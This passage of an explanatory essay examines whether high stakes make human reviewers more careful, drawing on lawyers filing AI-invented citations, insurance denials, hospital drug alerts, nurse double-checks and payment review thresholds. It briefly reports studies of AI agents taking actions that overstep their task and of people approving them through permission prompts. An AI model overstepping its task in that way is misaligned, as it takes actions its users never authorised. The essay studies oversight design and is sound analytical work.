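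The recent figures are probably incomplete as well. With the 117 cases found so far in the fourth quarter, 2026 has 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database contained only about 712 cases near the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found many of the older ones later. He may still find more cases from the summer of 2026, which would make the decline smaller.

Of the 50 most recent entries in a May 2026 version of Charlotin's database, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The database lists financial penalties for nine of the lawyers (median $2,500) and for none of the people representing themselves. These figures can't be used to compare high and low stakes, because people representing themselves could lose their own cases, and nobody knows how many people in either group used AI without a problem.

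The checking rule suggests that the fines provide only a modest incentive. Suppose that one in 100 of an AI's citations is invented, and that courts notice half of the invented ones. With a fine of $2,500, looking up a citation saves a lawyer

0.01 × 0.5 × $2,500 = $12.50

on average. That is the cost of two and a half minutes' work at $300 an hour, so the fine alone makes a quick look barely worthwhile. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case should make it clearly worthwhile, but only if the lawyer realises that the AI invents cases that often.

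Some lawyers say they didn't know they were relying on AI. This has been the most popular excuse since 2023, according to Ars Technica's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, and lawyers who use it tend to blame a subordinate. If the excuse is true, the lawyers signed documents without knowing there was any AI output to check. But they had an obvious motive to claim ignorance, and judges have found many of their excuses not credible.

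Lawyers who cite invented cases again after being caught are a greater problem for the view that high stakes make people check more carefully. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that don't exist. After the opposing lawyer pointed this out, the first lawyer filed more papers citing invented cases, including a paper that admitted "a serious error". The total reached 23 invented cases. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports a case from June 2026 in which lawyers filed a corrected brief that also contained fake cases.

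By then, these lawyers knew that their citations were unreliable and that the court and their opponents were watching, so they had every reason to be careful. A simple check would have exposed the errors. But lawyers who check everything after their first mistake don't make the news, so we can't tell from these cases how often such a warning fails.

### Insurance denials signed in seconds

Reviewers sometimes have almost nothing to lose from a mistake. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said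 that it took ten seconds to sign off 50 denials.

Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were hardly checking at all. When a denial is wrong, the patient has to pay the bill or spend time on an appeal. One patient received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. The insurer saves money and the doctor loses little or nothing, so even a much larger bill would give the doctor little reason to open the file.

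Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine tests and matches codes without using AI, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Patients can still be left with a large bill. Many of the denials may have been correct, and ProPublica's figures don't include a catch rate. But if matching the codes is enough to decide a claim, the doctor's signature adds no further check.

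### What incident reports leave out

Successful checks usually leave no public record, because an official who spots an extra zero just corrects it. Banks don't have to tell regulators about near misses, which are wrong payments that they recover. The Irish Times reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, but these numbers come from an unpublished internal document.

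Incident reports also lack a comparison with low-stakes errors. Suppose a bank's staff make 1,000 errors in small payments and 1,000 in large ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the small errors and 99% of the large ones. Reviewers then miss 100 small errors and ten large ones. If journalists report only the large ones, readers see ten costly errors that passed a human check, even though reviewers were a tenth as likely to miss an error in a large payment as in a small one. Such reports can show that high stakes don't guarantee a careful check, but not whether high stakes make one more likely.

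Knowing the outcome also makes an error look more obvious than it was. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Some of the doctors read versions that changed temporary harm to permanent harm and left everything else the same. This change lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points.

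The same thing can happen to someone reading about the London trade, because knowing what happened next makes it hard to imagine overlooking $196 billion in a confirmation box. At the time, the trader was expecting $58 million, had just seen that number on the screen, and had dismissed a list of warnings of a kind that often meant nothing.

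## Designing a review step that triggers only on expensive errors

A triggered review is a human check that runs only when an output passes a threshold the organisation has set, such as a sum of money or a severity level. Choosing which outputs to review this way can make sense even if high stakes don't make the reviewer more careful.

### What a cost threshold achieves by itself

In a hypothetical example, a company's software approves 100,000 payments a month, and 0.5% of them are wrong. A reviewer checks payments of $10,000 or more, which make up 2% of the 100,000. If large payments are wrong as often as small ones, the reviewer sees 2,000 payments, of which 10 are wrong. At three minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours a month.

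| | Reviewer catches 15% of errors | Reviewer catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught each month | 1.5 | 6 |
| Reviewing time per caught error | About 67 hours | About 17 hours |
| Errors below the threshold, which nobody sees | 490 | 490 |

Suppose the average error costs $50,000 above the threshold and $200 below it. Large errors then put $500,000 at risk each month and small ones $98,000, so reviewing 2% of the payments covers 84% of the possible loss. Even a reviewer who catches only 15% of the large errors saves $75,000 a month on average. Spending the same 100 hours on small payments would save only $1,200, even if the reviewer caught 60% of the errors in the payments reviewed.

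A threshold can therefore be worthwhile even if high stakes don't make the reviewer more attentive. But a threshold doesn't make the reviewer more careful either, and one who caught 60% of the large errors would save $300,000 instead of $75,000.

The review step should also consider how likely an error is, not just its cost. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a way to prioritize checks in databases of values that software has extracted from scientific papers. Automatic tests score each value on, for example, whether it is physically plausible and agrees with other records. People then review the most suspicious values first, which reduces an audit of ten thousand records to a few hundred. This method ignores cost and misses errors that look normal. A company that can roughly estimate the chance of an error and the resulting loss could multiply the two and review the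 outputs with the highest results first.

Reviewers need enough time for whatever the company chooses to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time available. If the company's payments double and the reviewer still has 100 hours, either each large payment gets 90 seconds or half of them get no review. The paper cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

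### Expensive errors that look cheap

The trigger depends on the apparent value of an output, which may be wrong. Suppose the company's software orders 500 crates of a part instead of 500 single parts. Each crate holds 100 parts at $10 each, so the order will cost $500,000. If the software also treats the crates as single parts when it calculates the order's value, it records $5,000, and the order goes through without a review. The opposite mistake, recording a $5,000 order as $500,000, would trigger a review even though it is much less dangerous.

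A review step that relies on the system's output to estimate an order's value can miss an expensive error, because the same error may make the value look low. Citigroup's London trader, for example, saw a value of 58 million for an order of $444 billion. The remedy is to also calculate the value from a separate source, such as the supplier's quotation, and to trigger a review if either figure is high.

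A review threshold applied to each output separately also misses errors that are expensive only in total. If a fault overcharges 10,000 customers by $20 each, the company owes them $200,000, but no single charge comes near a $10,000 threshold.

Severity is even harder to define than a sum of money. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares how three drug interaction databases rate severity and calls for a universal framework for classifying it. Without one, the same prescription could trigger a review at one hospital but not at another.

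Changing a single rule can greatly change how many prescriptions a review system flags. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied software that checks prescriptions at a hospital in Shanghai. In early 2024, it flagged between two and four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of a common nasal spray. In April, pharmacists revised the dose rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors had probably been prescribing the spray in much the same way before the revision.

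### Drug alerts ranked by severity

Hospitals have long sorted warnings by severity. Their prescribing software alerts doctors who order a drug that may interact dangerously with another. Here the software checks the doctor, rather than the other way round, but the alert resembles a triggered review because it prompts a second look at a decision that might do serious harm.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, analysed 71,350 alerts at two American medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one centre displayed alerts differently by severity. Doctors there complied with 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other centre.

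The first centre used "hard stops" for the most severe alerts, so doctors could not override them. The 100% compliance therefore reflects what the software allowed rather than how carefully doctors thought, and it is not strong support for the stakes account. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence. Doctors complied with 29% of them at the centre that ranked its alerts and 10% at the other, although the centres may also have differed in other ways.

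In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its old outpatient software, which blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, with a commercial system that marked severity only with colours, icons and labels. The new system also interrupted doctors more than five times as often and let them dismiss a whole batch of alerts with one click. Doctors accepted only 8.4% of its most severe alerts.

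The Shanghai hospital uses three levels, which differ in what the doctor has to do. The table shows how often an alert stopped the order in each system. For the two American studies, it covers only the most severe alerts.

| Alert | Could the doctor go ahead anyway? | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked alerts (Paterno and colleagues) | No | 100% |
| Unranked alerts (Paterno and colleagues) | Yes | 34% |
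| Boston, old software | No | 100% |
| Boston, new software | Yes, with one click | 8.4% |
| Shanghai, reminder | Yes | 1.0% |
| Shanghai, warning | Yes, after giving a reason | 54.2% |
| Shanghai, mandatory | No | 96.9% |

The results match what the software let doctors do much more closely than they match the severity of the danger. The three Shanghai levels also covered different kinds of mistakes, so the extra steps don't explain all of the difference between them. But labelling an alert "severe" evidently does little by itself. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* summarises another study of outpatient prescribing, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than the rest.

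Doctors who override a severe alert aren't necessarily careless. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of these decisions and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Almost half of all the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners, and the software didn't use patients' test results, so doctors had good reason to expect a false alarm even when an alert was labeled "very severe".

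*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A hospital that counts only overrides therefore can't tell how often its doctors are dismissing valid warnings and how often they are right to override the software.

### Double-checking dangerous medicines

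Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, much as a company might require a second signature on a large payment. The nurses are supposed to check independently, with neither telling the other what to expect.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give over 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses almost always involved a colleague, but they checked independently in only 1% of these cases. In 93% they shared information as they went, so the second nurse could easily repeat the first one's mistake. Doses that required a second check had about as many errors when nurses completed it (72 per 100) as when they skipped it or left it incomplete (71 per 100).

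The hospital's rule selected sensible medicines to check, since errors were about twice as common among them as among the others, but it did not make the checks effective. When nurses asked for an optional second check, there were fewer errors, 29 per 100 doses compared with 37. Those nurses may have been more careful in general, or people may check better when they have a doubt to resolve.

In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, researchers tested what happens when nurses really do work independently. They put 82 nurses through simulated medicine rounds with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. If the second nurse had been as attentive as a nurse working alone, and had missed different errors, the pair would have caught

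1 − (1 − 0.663)² = 0.886, or about 89%.

Experienced nurses accounted for all of the improvement, catching 82.5% of errors with a double-check and 63.2% alone. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the double-check made no significant difference (67.0% compared with 73.0% alone). These nurses caught more errors when they worked alone than as the first checker of a pair, probably because they expected their partner to catch what they missed. The double-check also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

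Other evidence is mixed. A systematic review led by Alain Koyama found only three good studies, one of which linked double-checking to fewer errors. In another, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, the share who noticed a wrong drug was 100% with double-checking and 54% without it, and the share who noticed a wrong dose was 33% with it and 9% without. But the pairs who double-checked were giving insulin while the others were giving a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy.

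ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites the same simulation as a reason to keep double-checks for selected medicines, provided they are independent. Westbrook would rather let nurses decide when they need one. She points to an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. However, the unit counted only errors that staff reported, which are usually a small fraction of the total. A feasibility study registered with ISRCTN, a clinical tr registry, is under way to prepare for a full trial of cutting routine double-checks.

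It isn't clear whether double-checking only dangerous drugs works better than double-checking all drugs. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors that units double-checking all drugs had. This is weak evidence against checking only high-alert drugs, because units that did no double-checking also reported frequent errors much less often than units that checked only those drugs. Units with more dangerous drugs, or more honest staff, may report more errors.

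Nurses seem to consider the stakes when deciding whether to check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which nurses under time pressure said they skip the check when the risk is low or when they feel sure of themselves and their colleagues.

But great danger doesn't guarantee a good check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have stopped at the double-check while treating a simulated child in an emergency. All 29 reached the patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and not noticed the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared an opioid in a room with planted hazards. The typical participant did one of the seven parts of a double-check, and fewer than half of the participants checked the dose.

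### Fewer prompts and clearer ones

Showing fewer prompts is an obvious remedy for approval fatigue. When the Boston hospital switched off its least severe interaction alerts, total alerts fell by half, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%.

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a similar change at a hospital in Baltimore. When an interaction alert was the only alert on an order, acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Even this increase may overstate the benefit, because the earlier figure includes the less serious alerts that the hospital then removed, so doctors may have responded to the severe ones exactly as before. Doctors also accepted slightly fewer allergy alerts, although the hospital had hoped they would accept more.

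Cutting prompts can make each one less effective. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules that people write in advance to control an AI agent. The rules reduced the number of prompts about actions that overstepped the agent's task, but people approved more of the ones they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically.

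Changing what a prompt contains looks more promising. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people decided whether to let an AI agent take actions, some of which would have done harm in combination with earlier steps. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones. With a display that explained the consequences, they approved 24.2% and 85.8%. The catch rate therefore rose from 45.0% to 75.8%, and the false rejection rate from 8.3% to 14.2%, which gives

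conventional prompt: d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.126 − (−1.383), or about 1.3

display of consequences: d′ = z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.701 − (−1.073), or about 1.8

People became more cautious and also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. When people saw the same facts in a plain chronological list, they approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

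Showing the evidence beside the output also saves time. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* recommends attaching the page, table cell and original text to each extracted value, so that a reviewer can check it in seconds. If this cut each review in the payments example from three minutes to 30 seconds, the 2,000 reviews would take about 17 hours instead of 100. The company could then lower its threshold to review more payments, or give the reviewer more time for the suspicious ones.

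### An independent judgement

A display can't draw attention to something that is missing from an output, however clearly it presents the rest. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal documents written with AI. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the document shows that the AI left out an important precedent, so the only way to find out is to do the research again.

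For outputs like these, the reviewer should reach their own answer before seeing the machine's. This takes a lot of time, and the reviewer can still give up a correct answer after seeing the machine's. In the heart-sound trial, people abandoned many correct first answers to agree with the AI. To avoid this, an organisation could have software compare the two answers and send any conflict to a second person, who would see both without knowing which came from the machine. This would preserve the value of the first answer, but disputed cases would take up another person's time.

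### Planted errors

Many airports test luggage screeners with threat image projection, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain. The software inserts pre-recorded images of weapons and other threats into X-rays of ordinary bags. It then shows screeners whether they found the threat, feedback they would rarely get from real bags.

The payments company could do the same by planting 40 wrong payments among the 2,000 that the reviewer sees each month and cancelling any that get through. This would take an extra two hours. If the reviewer caught 24 of the 40, the company could estimate the catch rate at 60%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points. Without planted errors, it wouldn't know how many real errors the reviewer had missed.

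The company should combine several months of results before praising or blaming individual reviewers. If five reviewers shared the work, each would see eight planted errors a month. A reviewer who normally catches 60% would, by chance, catch three or fewer of the eight about one month in six.

Planted errors might improve checking as well as measure it. They would raise the share of wrong payments from 0.5% to about 2.5%, which should weaken the rarity effect, and feedback on a missed one would show the reviewer that the software can fail. In the life-support simulation, a single failure made students check more. But those effects come from laboratory sessions lasting a few hours, and reviewers who see planted errors every week may learn to recognise them.

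The errors also have to resemble real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos before and after seeing an AI's scores. The researchers had replaced 26 of the scores with wrong ones, using only errors that people could verify from the video. That is fair to the experts, but a company that did the same would overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

### Warnings and named responsibility

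Warning reviewers that the system makes mistakes takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't fully undo the harm from bad advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of tissue samples for a fictional disease, with advice from an AI that made systematic errors. Participants followed less of the bad advice when they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they had read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

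The evidence for making a named person responsible is weaker. Only one of the experiments on accountability found that assigning responsibility reduced errors, and it tested students in a simulated cockpit.

Asking for written reasons can also become a formality. At the Shanghai hospital, a doctor who disagreed with a warning had to document why. Tang and colleagues report that doctors gave reasons for 25,844 flagged prescriptions, and the hospital issued 96.9% of them. Many of the reasons may have been good, but hardly anybody read them, because only 1,384 prescriptions went to a pharmacist for review. In 295 of those cases the pharmacist didn't answer within the 30 seconds allowed, and the software issued the prescription by default. Pharmacists objected to 220 prescriptions, but doctors could overrule them and did so 60 times. If an organisation wants written reasons to make people careful,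 somebody needs enough time to read them and the authority to block the decision.

### Random audits below the threshold

In the payments example, nobody looks at the 98,000 payments below the threshold. The company could check a random 1,000 of them each month, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each. If 0.5% are wrong, a perfect auditor would find about five errors, which cost $200 each. The purpose of the audit is to estimate how many errors the threshold lets through, since the money it recovers wouldn't justify the work.

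Even for that purpose, one month's audit gives only a rough estimate. With five errors in 1,000 payments, the total number of errors below the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,140. And if the software had made five very expensive errors that looked cheap, like the order for crates, the audit would have only a 5% chance of including any of them. Checking the recorded values against another source is a better way to find such errors.

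Auditors also need to agree on what counts as an error. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, the share of notes with a flagged error ranged from 28% to 97% depending only on how strict the review was. Reviewing a fifth of the notes gave an error rate within four percentage points of the full set's, so a sample can be enough when errors are common and the standard stays fixed.

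### A second check by software

Software can check every output, including those below the threshold. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. Different systems miss different errors, so a second system can catch many that the first one misses. The seven errors that none of them found were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted from a paper, so software, like people, has difficulty noticing omissions.

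Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which determine how useful such a check would be. Suppose the payments company's checking software flags 70% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones. Each month it would flag 350 wrong payments and 1,990 correct ones, and a reviewer would need 117 hours to check them. About 15% of the flagged payments would be wrong, compared with 0.5% of those above the cost threshold, so the reviewer would encounter errors 30 times as often.

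But the software would miss three of the ten large errors. If the reviewer caught 60% of the errors they saw, the company would save about $251,000, compared with $300,000 from reviewing all the large payments. A sensible company might do both if it had the time.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simulation of the main American food-assistance programme. The researchers first assume that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags. If AI flags only 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach their target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 do so by also reviewing some unflagged cases. If people instead correct only 60% of the flagged errors, the numbers are 17 and 24. Careless review can therefore do about as much harm as poor software, although these results depend on the assumed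 rates.

An AI reviewer may also skip checking entirely when the stated error rate is low. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial drafts by another AI. The model was told that looking up a figure would take three minutes and that a missed error would waste ten hours. A full check would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600). In almost every review, the model looked up either every figure or none, and it switched at about the error rate where checking became worthwhile. This is close to what the checking rule recommends, but an organisation that wants every large payment checked should require the lookups rather than leave the decision to the model.

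### Delay and undo

An organisation can give people a second chance to catch errors they miss at approval, for example by holding large payments for a day while somebody compares the accounts. Citigroup's staff found their errors in similar records after the approval step had failed. A delay only helps if somebody uses it to look at different evidence, and it isn't possible when a patient needs a drug at once.

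Being able to undo an action serves the same purpose. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a coding agent that could restore changed files did so in 66 of 102 dangerous runs. Only 3 of those 66 runs ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it restored nothing. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action is reversible. That would also improve the trigger, since an organisation could reserve review for irreversible actions and let people undo most mistakes afterwards.

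### Measuring whether the step works

Organisations usually record that a review took place, who approved the output and when. This log would look perfect even if the reviewer had approved all 2,000 large payments without reading them. Zhao and colleagues warn of the same problem in hospitals, where studies often count a documented second check as a real one.

Overall accuracy is no better a measure. The reviewer who approves everything is right about 1,990 of the 2,000 payments, or 99.5%. A careful reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct payments is right about 1,956, or 97.8%. The careful reviewer scores lower despite saving the company $300,000 a month, before subtracting the cost of about 40 wrongly rejected payments.

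The company can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, and the false rejection rate by having someone else re-examine the payments that the reviewer rejected. It needs to measure both regularly, because a reviewer may become less careful over time. To find out whether the stakes make any difference, the company could plant similar errors in payments just above the threshold and in the largest ones. If reviewers catch the same share of both, the extra money at risk is not making them more careful.

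Counting only the errors that reviewers find can be misleading. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, and that they detect fewer when reviewers pay less attention. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 60% to 15%, the monthly report would show one or two errors instead of six, and the company might conclude that its software had improved.
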